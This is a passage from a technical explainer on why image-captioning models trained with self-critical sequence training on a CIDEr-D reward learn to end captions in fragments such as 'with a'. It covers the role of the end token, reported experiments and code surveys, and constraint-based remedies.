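Most fragments repeat no important words or phrases, so clipping doesn't affect them. Some do repeat a phrase, as in the clock-tower caption, which contains "with a" twice. If a reference has the phrase only once, the second copy earns no credit, but this lowers the score only slightly because the phrase has a low weight. Counting "with" twice in the example's unfinished caption would lower the single-word similarity by only 2%. Clipping therefore does little to discourage repeated function words, although it works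 well against repeated nouns.

Four-word n-grams also miss the problem, although Vedantam and colleagues included longer n-grams partly to capture grammar. A four-word n-gram can show that "beach a a" is wrong. But "a beach with a" is normal within a longer sentence, and the scorer has no n-gram for the missing noun. To detect that the noun is missing, the scorer needs to represent the end of the caption, which it can do by counting the end token as a word.

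The original tests of CIDEr could not have revealed this weakness because they included no captions from a model trained to maximize the score. Vedantam and colleagues compared CIDEr with human judgments on captions written by people and by five captioning systems that predated the metric. They also checked that CIDEr-D ranked captions much as CIDEr did, and found a rank correlation of 0.94.

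## How does the end token let fragments in or keep them out?

Fragments appear when the training reward leaves out the end token, and they mostly disappear when the reward counts it as a word. Every captioning model generates this token to stop, but many training programs delete it before scoring the caption. The scored text then has no marker for where the caption ended, so the reward doesn't penalize stopping after "with a".

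### What the scorer receives

The use_eos setting controls whether the scorer receives the end token in *cst captioning* (Phan, Henter and colleagues, 2017), the public code for *Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning*. During reinforcement learning, the program samples a caption and stores each token as a number, with 0 for the end token. The array_to_str function in *utils.py* then prepares the caption for the scorer. It stops at the first end token, which it includes if use_eos is 1 and omits if use_eos is 0.

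| Sampled caption | Scored text, use_eos = 0 | Scored text, use_eos = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a dog on a beach + end | a dog on a beach | a dog on a beach + end |
| a dog on a beach with a + end | a dog on a beach with a | a dog on a beach with a + end |
| a dog on a beach with a (cut off by the length cap) | a dog on a beach with a | a dog on a beach with a |

When the setting is 0, the scorer can't distinguish the last two captions, although the model generated an end token in only one of them.

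The program prepares the sampled caption, the greedy caption and the references in the same way. The end token has to be in both the generated captions and the references, because CIDEr gives credit only for n-grams they share. The help text for use_eos mentions only the references, but the code adds the token to both.

Training changes the end token's probability even when the scorer never received that token, because the program copies the difference between the two scores to every position in the sampled caption, including the end token's.

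The default for use_eos is 0, which allows fragments. The README sets it to 1 in all three example commands that train on sampled captions, but anyone who leaves it out of a new command gets the default.

OFA-Sys' *Source code for ofasys.engine.criterion.scst_loss* (2022), from a library for training multimodal models, has no such switch and always appends the end token to the text of every generated caption and reference. According to a comment in the code, the reason is consistency with a saved table of idf weights. The comment does not mention fragments, so a programmer could apply this remedy without knowing about the problem.

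The two programs also differ in how they treat captions that reach the length cap. OFA-Sys adds the end token after decoding, so a caption cut off at "with a" counts as having an unfinished ending. In *cst captioning*, the same caption has no end token, so the penalty doesn't apply.

### How training could find and spread the fragments

The steps below, inferred from the SCST formula, explain how a model that almost never ends a caption with "a" could come to end half its captions that way.

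After cross-entropy training, the end token still has a small probability of following "with a". SCST samples captions at random, so some will end there. Random sampling may have produced fragments in about 3% of Zheng and colleagues' captions. Even at a rate of 1%, sampling one caption for each of the 113,287 training images would produce more than 1,100 fragments per pass.

Suppose the greedy caption is "a dog running on a beach" and the sampled caption adds "with a". In the earlier example, the sampled caption scored 53 points more, a reward difference of 0.53. If the end token had a probability of 0.01 after "with a", the push on its raw output is 0.53 × (1 − 0.01), or 0.52. For a word that already had a probability of 0.90, the push is only 0.05.

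Early stops are rare at first, so these large pushes are rare too. Let *p* be the probability of the end token after "with a", and suppose every other continuation scores the same as the greedy caption. The average push over many samples is then

$$0.53 \times p\,(1-p)$$

This is 0.005 when *p* is 0.01, 0.13 when *p* is 0.5, and 0.005 again when *p* is 0.99. Fragments should therefore spread slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off.

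The greedy baseline can strengthen the effect. Once the greedy caption ends in "with a", a sampled caption that correctly stops after "beach" scores 0.53 below the baseline, so training makes that stop less likely.

The decoder also uses the same parameters for every image, so raising the probability of stopping after "with a" for one image can raise it for others, including images for which sampling has not yet produced a fragment.

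Hu and colleagues counted fragments among the captions for 5,000 test images as training went on. The number grew, then leveled off at about half the captions. This fits the account above but does not test each step, because they did not track the probability of the end token.

Their finding that 89.8% of the fragments end in "a" also fits this explanation. The next word would usually be a noun or an adjective, which is harder to predict than "with" or "a". CIDEr-D favors stopping there when the model's prediction of the noun is uncertain.

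### Why counting the token discourages an early stop

When the reward counts the end token, the last words of the caption form new n-grams with it. A caption that stops after "on a beach" gains "beach + end", "a beach + end" and "on a beach + end", all normal endings. One that stops after "with a" gains "a + end" and "with a + end", which almost never occur in human captions. These last two n-grams earn no credit but increase the caption's norm.

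The increase is large because the scorer, as in the xmodaler code, gives the highest idf weight to n-grams missing from its document-frequency table. With a table built from COCO's 113,287 training images and natural logarithms, that weight is 11.6, compared with 4.7 for an n-gram that occurs in the captions of 1,000 images. The norm is calculated from the sum of the squared weights, to which the missing n-gram adds 135 and the more common one adds 22.

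A few unfinished captions in the references would change little. If "a + end" occurred for ten images, its weight would still be 9.3.

Hu and colleagues say the remedy works because the end token has a higher weight than function words such as "a". This is wrong for the token by itself if the idf table includes it. The token occurs in the references of every image, so its weight is log 1, or zero, the lowest possible weight. Their explanation holds for longer n-grams such as "a + end".

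The end token therefore leaves the single-word part of the score unchanged. It also leaves the length factor unchanged, because it adds one token to both the caption and the references. Its whole effect on the score comes from n-grams of two to four tokens.

### Rescoring the dog on the beach

Counting the end token in the earlier example requires a few more invented weights, on the same base-2 scale:

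| n | Finished caption | Ending in "with a" | Ending in "with a frisbee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | beach + end: 6 | a + end: 16.6 | frisbee + end: 7 |
| 3 | a beach + end: 7 | with a + end: 16.6 | a frisbee + end: 8 |
| 4 | on a beach + end: 8 | beach with a + end: 16.6 | with a frisbee + end: 9 |

None of these endings occurs in the five references. The highest possible weight for a collection of 102,400 images is 16.6. The references also have endings, which raise their norms slightly, from 20, 25 and 29 to 22, 27 and 31.

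For two-token n-grams, the finished caption's squared weight rises from 210 to 246. Its matched part stays at 50, so its similarity is 50 / (22 × √246) = 0.145. The unfinished caption's squared weight doubles, from 278 to 555, and its similarity is 65.2 / (22 × √555) = 0.126. The finished caption now has the higher similarity, whereas earlier it had the lower one, 0.173 against 0.196.

| | Finished | + "with a" | + "with a frisbee" |
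|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 0.404 | 0.408 | 0.330 |
| n = 2 | 0.145 | 0.126 | 0.153 |
| n = 3 | 0.106 | 0.118 | 0.131 |
| n = 4 | 0.071 | 0.095 | 0.098 |
| Average similarity | 0.182 | 0.187 | 0.178 |
| Length factor | 0.801 | 0.946 | 0.986 |
| **CIDEr-D on the usual scale** | **145.4** | **176.5** | **175.5** |

The next table adds captions that name the stick or the toy, assuming their endings have the same weights as those of "frisbee". Scores are comparable only within a column, because the references also differ between columns.

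| Caption | Without the token | With the token |
|---|---|---|
| a dog running on a beach | 156.6 | 145.4 |
| a dog running on a beach with a | 209.8 | 176.5 |
| a dog running on a beach with a frisbee | 190.0 | 175.5 |
| a dog running on a beach with a toy | 217.8 | 216.7 |
| a dog running on a beach with a stick | 255.1 | 251.2 |

The fragment still scores higher than the short finished caption, but by 31 points instead of 53. Most of the remaining gap comes from length, since the two captions score 186.6 and 181.5 before the length factor is applied.

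A reference that ends in the same place would raise the finished caption's score. If the third reference were "a large dog playing near the ocean on a beach", the finished caption would score 196.5 before the length factor, 10 points more than the fragment. The length factor would reduce that to 157.4, still less than the fragment's 176.5.

The token has a bigger effect on whether finishing the phrase raises the average score. Without the token, stopping after "with a" scored 19.8 points more than naming the wrong object, but with the token it scores only 1.0 point more. If the model is choosing between "stick" and "frisbee", naming the object now scores higher on average than stopping if the model picks "stick" more than about 1% of the time, compared with 30% without the token. If "toy" is the only noun that matches, this threshold falls from 71% to about 2%.

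In this example, counting the token mainly encourages the model to add a noun after "with a", and does much less to encourage it to stop at "beach". The reward does not ensure that the noun is right, so the caption with the nonexistent frisbee scores 30 points more than the short, correct one. The frisbee caption also scored higher without the token, so counting the token did not create this problem, but it does not solve it either.

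Real fragments gain less than the one in the example. In Guo and colleagues' models, they raised an affected caption's score by roughly 12%. In the example, counting the end token lowers the fragment's score by about 9% relative to the finished caption's. A similar reduction would cancel most of a 12% gain, which may be why the remedy works on COCO even for captions that score higher when they stop early.

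### Reports that the remedy works

Rennie and colleagues wrote that including the end token "completely resolved" the problem. They gave no bad-ending rates, with or without the token.

Phan and colleagues found the same problem in video captioning. Their models, trained on the MSR-VTT video dataset, produced captions such as "a woman is talking to a" and "a woman is talking about a". They then included the end token when computing the reward and reported that this "substantially prevents" incomplete sentences. Their claim is weaker than Rennie and colleagues', and their paper also gives no count of incomplete captions.

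Phan and colleagues suspected that their models had difficulty predicting the end token and that common pairs such as "to a" and "about a" raised the CIDEr reward. The CIDEr formula supports the second suspicion. The reward probably causes the difficulty with the end token, since Guo and colleagues' models had a bad-ending rate of 0.0 before reinforcement learning.

Phan and colleagues' best model counted the end token and still reached a CIDEr score of 54.2, compared with 51.7 for the best earlier system. The README for *cst captioning* includes the token in the command for that model. Phan and colleagues did not report a matching run without the token, so it is unknown whether counting it lowered the score.

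Hu and colleagues released SacreEOS, a Python library for SCST, with a small demonstration that trains a captioning model with and without the end token. The expected output in the README, as reproduced on ecosyste.ms, is no fragments with the token and 531 without it. The README does not list how many captions the program checks, so the fragment rate cannot be calculated.

The README also warns that a few fragments may appear even with the token, because the demonstration has little training data. Counting the token changes which captions earn a higher reward, but it does not rule out any ending, so a poorly trained model can still produce a fragment.

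### The controlled comparison

The best evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, who trained a Transformer on COCO with four random seeds. For each seed, they trained the model with cross-entropy for 8 epochs, then trained two copies of it with SCST for 20 epochs. Only the first copy's reward and idf table included the end token. They also deleted the fragments from the second copy's captions and rescored those captions.

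The table gives the CIDEr-D scores on the Karpathy test images.

| | With the token | Without the token | Bad-ending rate without the token | Cleaned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 128.4 | 131.2 | 48.3% | 127.8 |
| Seed 2 | 129.0 | 130.9 | 49.3% | 127.4 |
| Seed 3 | 129.0 | 131.0 | 50.3% | 127.5 |
| Seed 4 | 129.1 | 130.7 | 50.4% | 126.8 |
| Average | 128.9 | 130.9 | 49.6% | 127.3 |
| Ensemble | 133.0 | 134.9 | 50.2% | 131.2 |

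Leaving out the end token raised the score for every seed, by 1.6 to 2.8 points. The lowest score without the token, 130.7, is above the highest single-model score with it, 129.1, so chance differences between seeds are unlikely to explain the gap.

The models trained without the end token in their reward have an advantage because their reward is closer to the test metric. The evaluation program scores plain text without the end token, however the model was trained. A model whose reward includes the token learns to avoid endings that would still raise its test score.

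Combining four models in an ensemble left the bad-ending rate at 50.2%. An ensemble usually reduces errors that only one of its members makes, so the four models probably learned to stop early in similar places.

On the validation images, the average score rose from 126.9 with the end token to 129.8 without it, then fell to 126.0 after cleaning. Individual seeds gained between 2.0 and 4.3 points without the token. Seed 1 gained the most, partly because its score with the token, 125.8, was the lowest of the four.

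Hu and colleagues describe the models trained with the end token as free of fragments but do not report a bad-ending rate for them, so their experiment measures the token's effect on the score more precisely than its effect on the captions. The difference in captions is still large, since the models trained without the token ended about half their captions in fragments.

### Four ways to include or omit the token

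A program can include the end token in the captions it scores, in the table of idf weights, or in both. The comparison above changed both together. Hu and colleagues also describe the two cases where only one includes the token, but they give no scores or bad-ending rates for them.

| | Token in the idf table | Token not in the idf table |
|---|---|---|
| **Token in the reward** | baseline score, no fragments | lower score, fragments |
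| **Token not in the reward** | lower score, fragments | higher score, fragments |

The formula explains the results when the program includes the token in both the table and the reward, or in neither. It does not explain why the score drops when the token is only in the table. In that case, the table has extra entries such as "beach + end", but the scorer never looks them up. The ordinary n-grams keep the same weights, because adding a token to the end of each reference changes neither the number of images whose references contain "on a beach" nor the total number of images. Both programs in the bottom row should therefore give every caption exactly the same reward.

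When use_eos is 0, *cst captioning* leaves the end token out of the captions it scores, but its script for computing idf weights still adds it. The CIDEr formula gives no reason to expect a lower score from this than from leaving the token out of both, so something else must have caused the difference in score between the two programs. It could be random variation between training runs or another difference in the code, such as how the programs handle full stops.

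When the token is in the reward but not in the table, every n-gram that contains it gets the highest weight. "Beach + end" then lowers the score as much as "a + end" if neither occurs in the references, so an unfinished ending is no longer penalized more than an ordinary one that does not match. In the example, the fragment scores 271.4 and the short finished caption scores 212.7, a 28% advantage for the fragment. Its advantage is 21% when the token is in both places and 34% when it is in neither.

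As a single word, the end token also gets the highest weight in this case, and it matches every reference. The finished caption's single-word similarity rises from 0.40 to 0.85, mostly because of a token that all finished captions have. Adding the wrong noun now lowers that similarity by only 5%, instead of 19%. A reward that depends less on naming the right objects could well produce a lower test score, as Hu and colleagues report.

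The formula explains less clearly why fragments survive here. The caption with the wrong noun scores 269.0, almost as much as the fragment, and the one with "stick" scores 350.1. Naming the object would still raise the expected score if the model picked "stick" about 3% of the time. The weaker penalty makes fragments more likely than when the token is in both places, but this example doesn't imply that they would be common.

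This is also the only case in which the end token by itself actually outweighs function words, as Hu and colleagues say it does in the standard method. They report that this case produces fragments, so a high weight for the token by itself cannot be why the remedy works.

### Why cleaned captions score below those trained with the token

Captions from a model trained without the end token do not match those from a model trained with it, even after the fragments are deleted. On the test images, the cleaned captions scored lower for all four seeds, by 0.6 to 2.3 points. The average difference is 1.5 points, although Hu and colleagues report 1.1. On the validation images, the cleaned captions scored lower for three seeds and 0.6 points higher for seed 1.

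One reason is that deleting "with a" makes a caption two words shorter, while a model trained with the token can put a complete phrase there instead. That phrase can raise the test score even if it is wrong, as with the frisbee in the example.

Another possible reason is that the models learned different things about the images. Without the token, stopping before an uncertain noun is often the best choice, so the reward does less to train the model to tell a stick from a frisbee. Hu and colleagues favor an explanation of this kind and call omitting the token an obstacle to generating "semantically meaningful content".

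The reported scores cannot separate the two reasons, because a longer caption and a more accurate one can both raise CIDEr-D. The researchers do not report caption lengths. Comparing captions of equal length, or having people check the objects each model names, would help show whether the model trained with the token describes images better.

The cleaning rule could also account for part of the difference, because it may delete a final "on" that belongs in the caption. This effect is probably small, since few of the fragments end in "on".

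Deleting fragments lowered the average test score by 3.6 points, but training with the end token from the start of SCST lowered it by only 2.0. The drop from deletion therefore overstates what a model would lose by never learning to produce fragments.

The same is probably true of Guo and colleagues' results, where deleting the fragments removed almost half of the gain from SCST. If the ratio in Hu and colleagues' experiment applied to those models, fragments would account for about a quarter of the gain. This estimate is rough because Guo and colleagues used older models and did not train a version that counted the end token.

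## How far did published scores depend on the fragments?

In the four-seed experiment, leaving the end token out of the reward raised a Transformer's CIDEr score by 2.0 points on average. Competing systems often differed by less than that, and many papers do not mention whether the reward included the token. Hu and colleagues therefore inspected the training code of 25 captioning systems from 2018 to 2022. Twelve included the token, eight left it out, and the code for the other five was unavailable.

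| Year | Counted the token | Omitted it | No code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Up-Down | | GCN-LSTM |
| 2019 | SGAE, Object Relation Transformer, AoANet | | HAN, LBPF, RDN |
| 2020 | Luo's SCST variant, X-Transformer, Unified-VLP | Meshed-Memory Transformer | |
| 2021 | | GET, DLCT, RSTNet | |
| 2022 | PureT, ExpansionNet, BLIP, OFA, ER-SAN | CaMEL, GRIT, S2 Transformer, Xmodal-Ctx | CIIC |

The eight systems that omitted the token are all from 2020 or later, and they make up half of the systems from that period whose classification is known. Hu and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 25 systems, so the share in the whole field could differ.

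The eight may not reflect eight separate decisions. The survey lists the same repository for GET and DLCT, and the code for the Meshed-Memory Transformer and CaMEL comes from one GitHub account. A team that builds on existing code inherits its treatment of the end token, perhaps without noticing.

ExpansionNet is Hu and colleagues' own system, so they had an interest in showing that some of its rivals had an unfair advantage. But they list the exact code version they inspected for each system, so anyone can repeat the check.

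The check is usually simple. In both OFA's training code and the OFA-Sys library, one short function appends the end token.

A few sample captions cannot replace this check, because about half the captions from a model trained without the token are complete. Five captions picked at random would all be complete about 3% of the time, but researchers rarely pick examples at random, and 5,000 test images give them about 2,500 complete captions to choose from. A fragment among the published examples is good evidence that the reward omitted the token, but a lack of fragments is only weak evidence that the reward included it. A full set of captions would show whether it did, and Hu and colleagues accepted one in place of code when they classified a system as counting the token.

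### Retraining three systems without the token

Hu and colleagues also took three systems that counted the token and retrained them without it.

| System | Images | With the token | Without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AoANet | test | 127.6 | 131.0 | 3.4 |
| | validation | 126.2 | 130.3 | 4.1 |
| X-Transformer | test | 131.8 | 133.5 | 1.7 |
| | validation | 130.1 | 132.3 | 2.2 |
| ExpansionNet | test | 143.7 | 145.3 | 1.6 |
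| | validation | 143.0 | 145.7 | 2.7 |

The ExpansionNet scores appear to be for an ensemble, since the survey gives 140.4 for the single model. Hu and colleagues report only one score per setting, so part of AoANet's larger gain may be due to chance, like the differences between seeds in the earlier experiment.

These gains are about as large as a year of progress. The best test score in the survey rose by 2 to 3 points a year, from 127.6 in 2018 to 129.8 in 2019, 132.8 in 2020 and 135.6 in 2021. The paper's text gives slightly different scores for the best systems of 2019 and 2020, 129.6 and 131.4, a gain of only 1.8 points.

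The jump to 154.9 in 2022 does not depend on fragments. OFA achieved that score while counting the token, and still finished more than 10 points ahead of every other system in the survey.

### Rankings that could change

The Meshed-Memory Transformer omitted the token and scored 131.2, 1.4 points more than AoANet, which counted the token and scored 129.8. Across the retrained systems and the four seeds, omitting the token added between 1.6 and 3.4 points on the test images. Subtracting that gain from the Meshed-Memory Transformer's score leaves 127.8 to 129.6, which would put AoANet ahead.

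This does not prove that AoANet is the better system. Hu and colleagues did not retrain the Meshed-Memory Transformer with the token, so its actual gain is unknown. At the low end of the range, AoANet would lead by 0.2 points, less than the difference between seeds. AoANet's retrained version also scored 2.2 points below the published one, and the Meshed-Memory Transformer would stay ahead of that lower score even after the largest deduction.

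The Meshed-Memory Transformer led by 2.5 points on the COCO server, where both papers used ensembles. Omitting the end-of-sequence token added 1.9 points to Hu and colleagues' Transformer ensemble and 1.6 to the ExpansionNet ensemble, so the Meshed-Memory Transformer would probably still lead if both papers had included the token.

The table applies the same deduction to three more pairs. A negative number means that the system that counted the token would be ahead.

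| Omitted the token | Counted the token | Published lead | Lead after the deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMEL, 138.9 | PureT, 138.2 | 0.7 | −2.7 to −0.9 |
| Meshed-Memory Transformer, 131.2 | AoANet, 129.8 | 1.4 | −2.0 to −0.2 |
| RSTNet, 135.6 | X-Transformer, 132.8 | 2.8 | −0.6 to 1.2 |
| GRIT, 144.2 | ExpansionNet, 140.4 | 3.8 | 0.4 to 2.2 |

RSTNet had the best 2021 score in the survey, so most of that year's apparent progress could have come from fragments. This applies only to the surveyed systems, which don't include VinVL, a strong captioner from the same year.

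Counting the end-of-sequence token and deleting the fragments both lower the score, so a researcher who knows about the problem has a reason to leave it alone. Hu and colleagues describe this as a choice between less competitive results and badly formed captions. Newcomers who have never heard of the problem are also pushed toward code that produces fragments, because it scores higher.

### The SacreEOS signature

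Hu and colleagues' answer is disclosure. Their *SacreEOS* library generates a short signature that researchers can print beside their scores. They took the idea from SacreBLEU, a tool that serves the same purpose for BLEU scores in machine translation. One of the two most common signatures is

`STANDARD_wInit+Cider-D[n4,s6.0]+average[nspi5]+1.0.0`

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `STANDARD` | the reward counts the end token |
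| `wInit` | the program built an idf table before training (probable meaning) |
| `Cider-D[n4,s6.0]` | the reward is CIDEr-D, with n-grams of up to four words and σ = 6 |
| `average[nspi5]` | the baseline is an average reward, with five sampled captions per image |
| `1.0.0` | the version of the library |

Neither the paper nor the README defines `wInit`. It probably does not mean that the idf table includes the end token, because the README also uses it for the mode that leaves the token out of both the table and the reward.

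A researcher can get a signature by answering a few questions on the command line or by computing the training loss with the library, which then generates the signature and checks the inputs. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the first method relies on honest and correct answers. They gave the library no default mode because they decline to decide which of the two modes is correct.

The signature describes how a model was trained, but it does not include the number of fragments, and readers cannot use it to convert a score from one mode to the other. Reporting the bad-ending rate next to CIDEr would be more direct and would also reveal fragments with other causes.

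### Human ratings of fluency

*Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (2021) seems to contradict all this. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues rated captions from four models and from people for 500 COCO test images, without knowing the source of each caption. They gave each caption up to 5 points each for accuracy and coverage, averaged the two, and subtracted penalties for problems such as poor fluency. The average fluency penalty was only 0.01, and they concluded that fluency was no longer crucial for ranking captioning models.

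Their rubric deducts at least 0.5 for a broken sentence. If half of a model's captions ended in fragments, its average penalty would be at least 0.25. Even if the raters had given each fragment only the 0.1 deduction for an easily corrected error, the average would be 0.05. The last column below shows the largest share of captions that could have been broken sentences, given each model's penalty.

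| Captions from | Training | Fluency penalty | Broken sentences, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-Down | cross-entropy only | 0.014 | 2.8% |
| Unified-VLP | CIDEr, token counted | 0.004 | 0.8% |
| VinVL-base | CIDEr, not in the survey | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| VinVL-large | CIDEr, not in the survey | 0.005 | 1.0% |
| People | | 0.019 | 3.8% |

None of the four models is among the eight that Hu and colleagues found to omit the token. They found that Up-Down counted it, but Kasai and colleagues used a version without CIDEr training. The low penalty therefore does not show that captioning models in general had stopped producing fragments by 2021.

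The Unified-VLP result is independent evidence for the remedy. Its developers trained it on CIDEr with the token in the reward, and at most about 1% of its captions were broken sentences.

The ratings also show that a model can beat people on CIDEr without fragments. VinVL-large scored 141.8 on CIDEr and the human captions scored 111.5, but raters scored the human captions higher, 4.56 to 4.25. Most of the difference in ratings was in coverage, because the models tended to leave out important details.

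### Has reporting improved since 2023?

The signature does not seem to have been widely adopted. Web and preprint searches found no paper that reports one except Hu and colleagues' own, though such searches can miss papers.

The ambiguity persists in Liang's *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (2025). Liang trained a COCO captioner with CIDEr as the reward, and GRPO reached 100.0, compared with 97.6 for SCST and 84.3 for cross-entropy alone. Liang gives no signature and does not state whether the reward counts the end token. The comparison between GRPO and SCST is fair if both used the same reward. But the end token alone can produce a difference at least as large as the 2.4-point gap between them, so comparing either score with another paper's is risky.

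Researchers still use CIDEr as a reward in 2026, mostly for short texts and specialized tasks, such as Wang and colleagues' captioning of aerial images. *READ More than What You See* (2026) tests CIDEr and ROUGE as rewards for audio description, the narration of films for blind viewers. Training on CIDEr gave a slightly better CIDEr score, but training on ROUGE gave better results on task-specific measures when the reward also included a coherence term.

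Developers of large vision-language captioners have mostly moved from CIDEr to other rewards, though fragments do not seem to be the reason. Tang and colleagues argue that human reference captions are often incomplete or wrong, so a model that imitates them repeats their omissions and errors.

CIDEr is also "highly unreliable" for detailed descriptions, according to *The Devil is in the EOS* (Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva, 2025). On DOCCI, whose references average 136 words, nearly all the paper's models scored between 0 and 1. On a dataset with shorter references, the model with the best score for objects, attributes and relations had the worst CIDEr score.

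Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva blame the growing number of n-grams that can fail to match. CIDEr-D's length factor would be an even simpler explanation if their scorer used it, since it leaves a caption 20 words shorter than its reference with only 0.4% of its score.

The newer rewards measure content more directly. *VCap* (2026) still compares each caption with a reference, but it uses what it calls a Witness–Adjudicator reward. One of the rewards in *Re³Cap* (2026) uses the image-text model CLIP.

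Captioning rewards still need to account for length and endings. *BalCapRL* (2026) argues that a reward must discourage captions that are too short as well as too long, as CIDEr-D's length factor does. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* has separate reward terms for length and for the last part of a caption, but the ending term addresses generic or invented content rather than unfinished phrases.

Models can exploit these rewards too. When the reward measured only how many questions a caption could answer, Tang and colleagues found that captions became less accurate late in training while the reward kept rising.

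## Can grammar constraints or penalties remove the fragments?

Grammar constraints can remove the fragments. Guo and colleagues tested two ways of limiting the words a model can choose during reinforcement learning, and both reduced the bad-ending rate to 0.0. The evidence for penalties is weaker. Several teams have added a second metric or a grammar score to the reward, but none reports how often the resulting captions end in a fragment, and at least one of the models still produced some. Repairing captions after training is easier, but the model still tends to generate fragments.

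### Allowing only familiar word sequences

Guo and colleagues collect every run of three or four words in COCO's training captions and discard those that occur fewer than five times. The remaining n-grams form a set *F*. During training, the model can sample a word *k* at position *t* only if the word and the ones just before it form an n-gram in *F*:

$$\alpha_t[k] = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } (w_{t-n+1}, \dots, w_{t-1}, k) \in F \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

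With four-word n-grams, the model can choose "dog" after "beach with a" only if "beach with a dog" occurs at least five times in the training captions. This mask reduced the choice at each position from more than 9,000 words to 56 on average.

The published sampling formula would not exclude any words. It multiplies the word probabilities by α and then applies a softmax, which gives every word a positive probability, including those multiplied by zero. The program presumably removes the forbidden words outright, since the model was left with 56 choices.

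Guo and colleagues do not explain how the mask treats the end token, which determines whether it can block "with a" at the end of a caption. A mask that always allowed the token would not prevent early stops, while one that never allowed it would make every caption run to the length cap and cut many off mid-phrase. A bad-ending rate of 0.0 makes sense only if the n-grams include the end token, so that the mask forbids "with a + end" as too rare.

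Both the mask and counting the end token in the reward rely on the fact that people almost never end a caption with "with a". The mask applies this as a strict cutoff, so if five training captions happened to end that way, the three-word mask would allow the ending everywhere. The four-word mask is safer because it would allow the ending only if all five also had the same word before "with".

The mask also uses more context than a list of final words does. It could allow a caption to end in "the television on" but not in "a bus on", if only the first ending is common enough.

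The mask can leave the model with no permitted next word. Suppose a three-word sequence occurs six times in the training captions, each time followed by a different word. Each of the six resulting four-word sequences occurs only once, below the required five, so the mask forbids them all. Guo and colleagues do not describe their rule for such cases. Ending the caption there could create a new fragment.

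### Using a language model instead of a list

In their other method, Guo and colleagues train a small language model on the COCO captions without the images. It estimates how likely each word is given all the words before it, and the captioner can choose only words whose estimated probability is above a minimum. The minimum starts at 0.00005 and doubles at every position. Because the probabilities add up to one, the minimum also limits how many words qualify.

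| Position | Minimum probability | Most words that can qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | all 9,488 |
| 5 | 0.0008 | 1,250 |
| 9 | 0.0128 | 78 |
| 12 | 0.1024 | 9 |
| 15 | 0.8192 | 1 |
| 16 | 1.6384 | 0 |

In "a person holding a cell phone in a", the end token would be at position 9. The captioner could stop there only if the language model assigned the end token a probability of at least 1.3%, which is unlikely after "in a".

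Taken literally, the rule also limits captions to 15 tokens, including the end token. It is strictest late in the caption, where it can exclude good nouns along with bad endings. At position 12, a noun needs a probability of at least 10%, but so many nouns can follow "with a" that perhaps none would qualify. COCO captions average 10.5 words, so this could affect captions of ordinary length.

### Scores with the constraints

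The table compares the constrained models with ordinary SCST on the Karpathy test images. The bad-ending rate is 0.0 in every row except the first.

| Method | CIDEr without attention | CIDEr with attention | BLEU-4 with attention | METEOR with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCST, as generated | 101.8 | 105.7 | 32.3 | 25.2 |
| SCST, fragments deleted | 96.1 | 100.8 | 30.8 | 24.1 |
| Three-word mask | 95.1 | 100.4 | 28.7 | 25.0 |
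| Four-word mask | 96.7 | 102.0 | 30.2 | 25.6 |
| Language model | 99.4 | 105.9 | 32.8 | 25.4 |

With attention, the language-model constraint matched ordinary SCST's score without using fragments, which put it 5.1 points above the cleaned score. Without attention, it scored 3.3 points above the cleaned score but 2.4 points below ordinary SCST's original score.

The masks did less well. The four-word mask scored 0.6 and 1.2 points above the cleaned captions, and the three-word mask scored slightly below them. Guo and colleagues report only one score for each model, and cleaned scores in Hu and colleagues' experiment varied by 1.0 point between seeds, so differences this small could be due to chance.

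The language model also lost its advantage over the four-word mask on the COCO server, scoring 104.3 to the mask's 104.7. Ordinary SCST scored 109.3 there, with fragments in 72.7% of its captions. Guo and colleagues don't report a server score with the fragments removed. If each fragment added about 11 points to its caption's score, as on the Karpathy images, removing them would lower the overall score to about 101, roughly 3 points below both constrained models. The estimate is rough because the server test uses more references per image.

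These models differ from the baseline in their sampling as well as in their constraints. For each image, Guo and colleagues sample ten captions and train on the one with the highest reward, whereas ordinary SCST uses a single sample. This could account for some of the improvement in CIDEr, but it is unlikely to explain the absence of fragments, because choosing the highest reward should favor them. If 1% of samples end in a fragment, about 10% of images will have at least one such caption among ten samples, and that caption will often have the highest reward.

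Guo and colleagues trained a version with ten samples and no mask, but they show only its training curve. Its final scores and bad-ending rate would help separate the effect of the mask from the effect of using ten samples. They report that training with the four-word mask was almost twice as fast as ordinary SCST.

Although the four-word mask is built from common phrases, 77.8% of the captions from the model that used it did not occur in the training set, compared with 59.3% for ordinary SCST. A caption that ends in a fragment is almost certain to count as new, so the share of new captions among ordinary SCST's complete captions was probably below 59.3%, unless the researchers deleted the fragments first.

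### What people preferred

Guo and colleagues also asked ten volunteers to compare captions for 200 test images, with at least five judgments per image. Volunteers saw one caption from the attention model with the four-word mask and one from ordinary SCST, in random order, and could also rate the two as about the same.

The masked model won 400 comparisons, tied 349 and lost 251. It won 61% of the comparisons that were not ties.

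The SCST captions still had their fragments, so some of these wins may reflect only the broken endings. At a bad-ending rate of 43.7%, about 437 of the 1,000 judgments would have involved a fragment. The masked model won only 400 in total, so volunteers probably did not prefer the finished caption every time. They may have overlooked some fragments or thought the finished caption described the image less well. Comparing the masked model's captions with cleaned SCST captions would show whether the mask improves the description as well as the ending.

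### Constraints or the end token?

Guo and colleagues did not test their constraints on a model whose reward counts the end token. For a fair comparison, researchers would train four versions of the same captioner, one with the constraints, one with the end token counted in the reward, one with both, and one with neither. All four would start from the same cross-entropy model and sample the same number of captions per image, and each would be trained with several seeds. The researchers would need to report caption length and the bad-ending rate alongside CIDEr, and ask people to check whether the named objects are in the picture.

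The last check matters because a mask blocks certain endings without changing the reward. In the earlier example of the dog on the beach, a mask would rule out the caption ending in "with a", but the caption with the nonexistent frisbee would still score higher than the short, correct one. The model could therefore replace its fragments with wrong guesses, as it could when the reward counted the end token.

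Counting the end token is much simpler than using a mask, since it needs no table of n-grams and no rule for dead ends. However, a mask also works with rewards that do not compare n-grams.

### How large would a penalty have to be?

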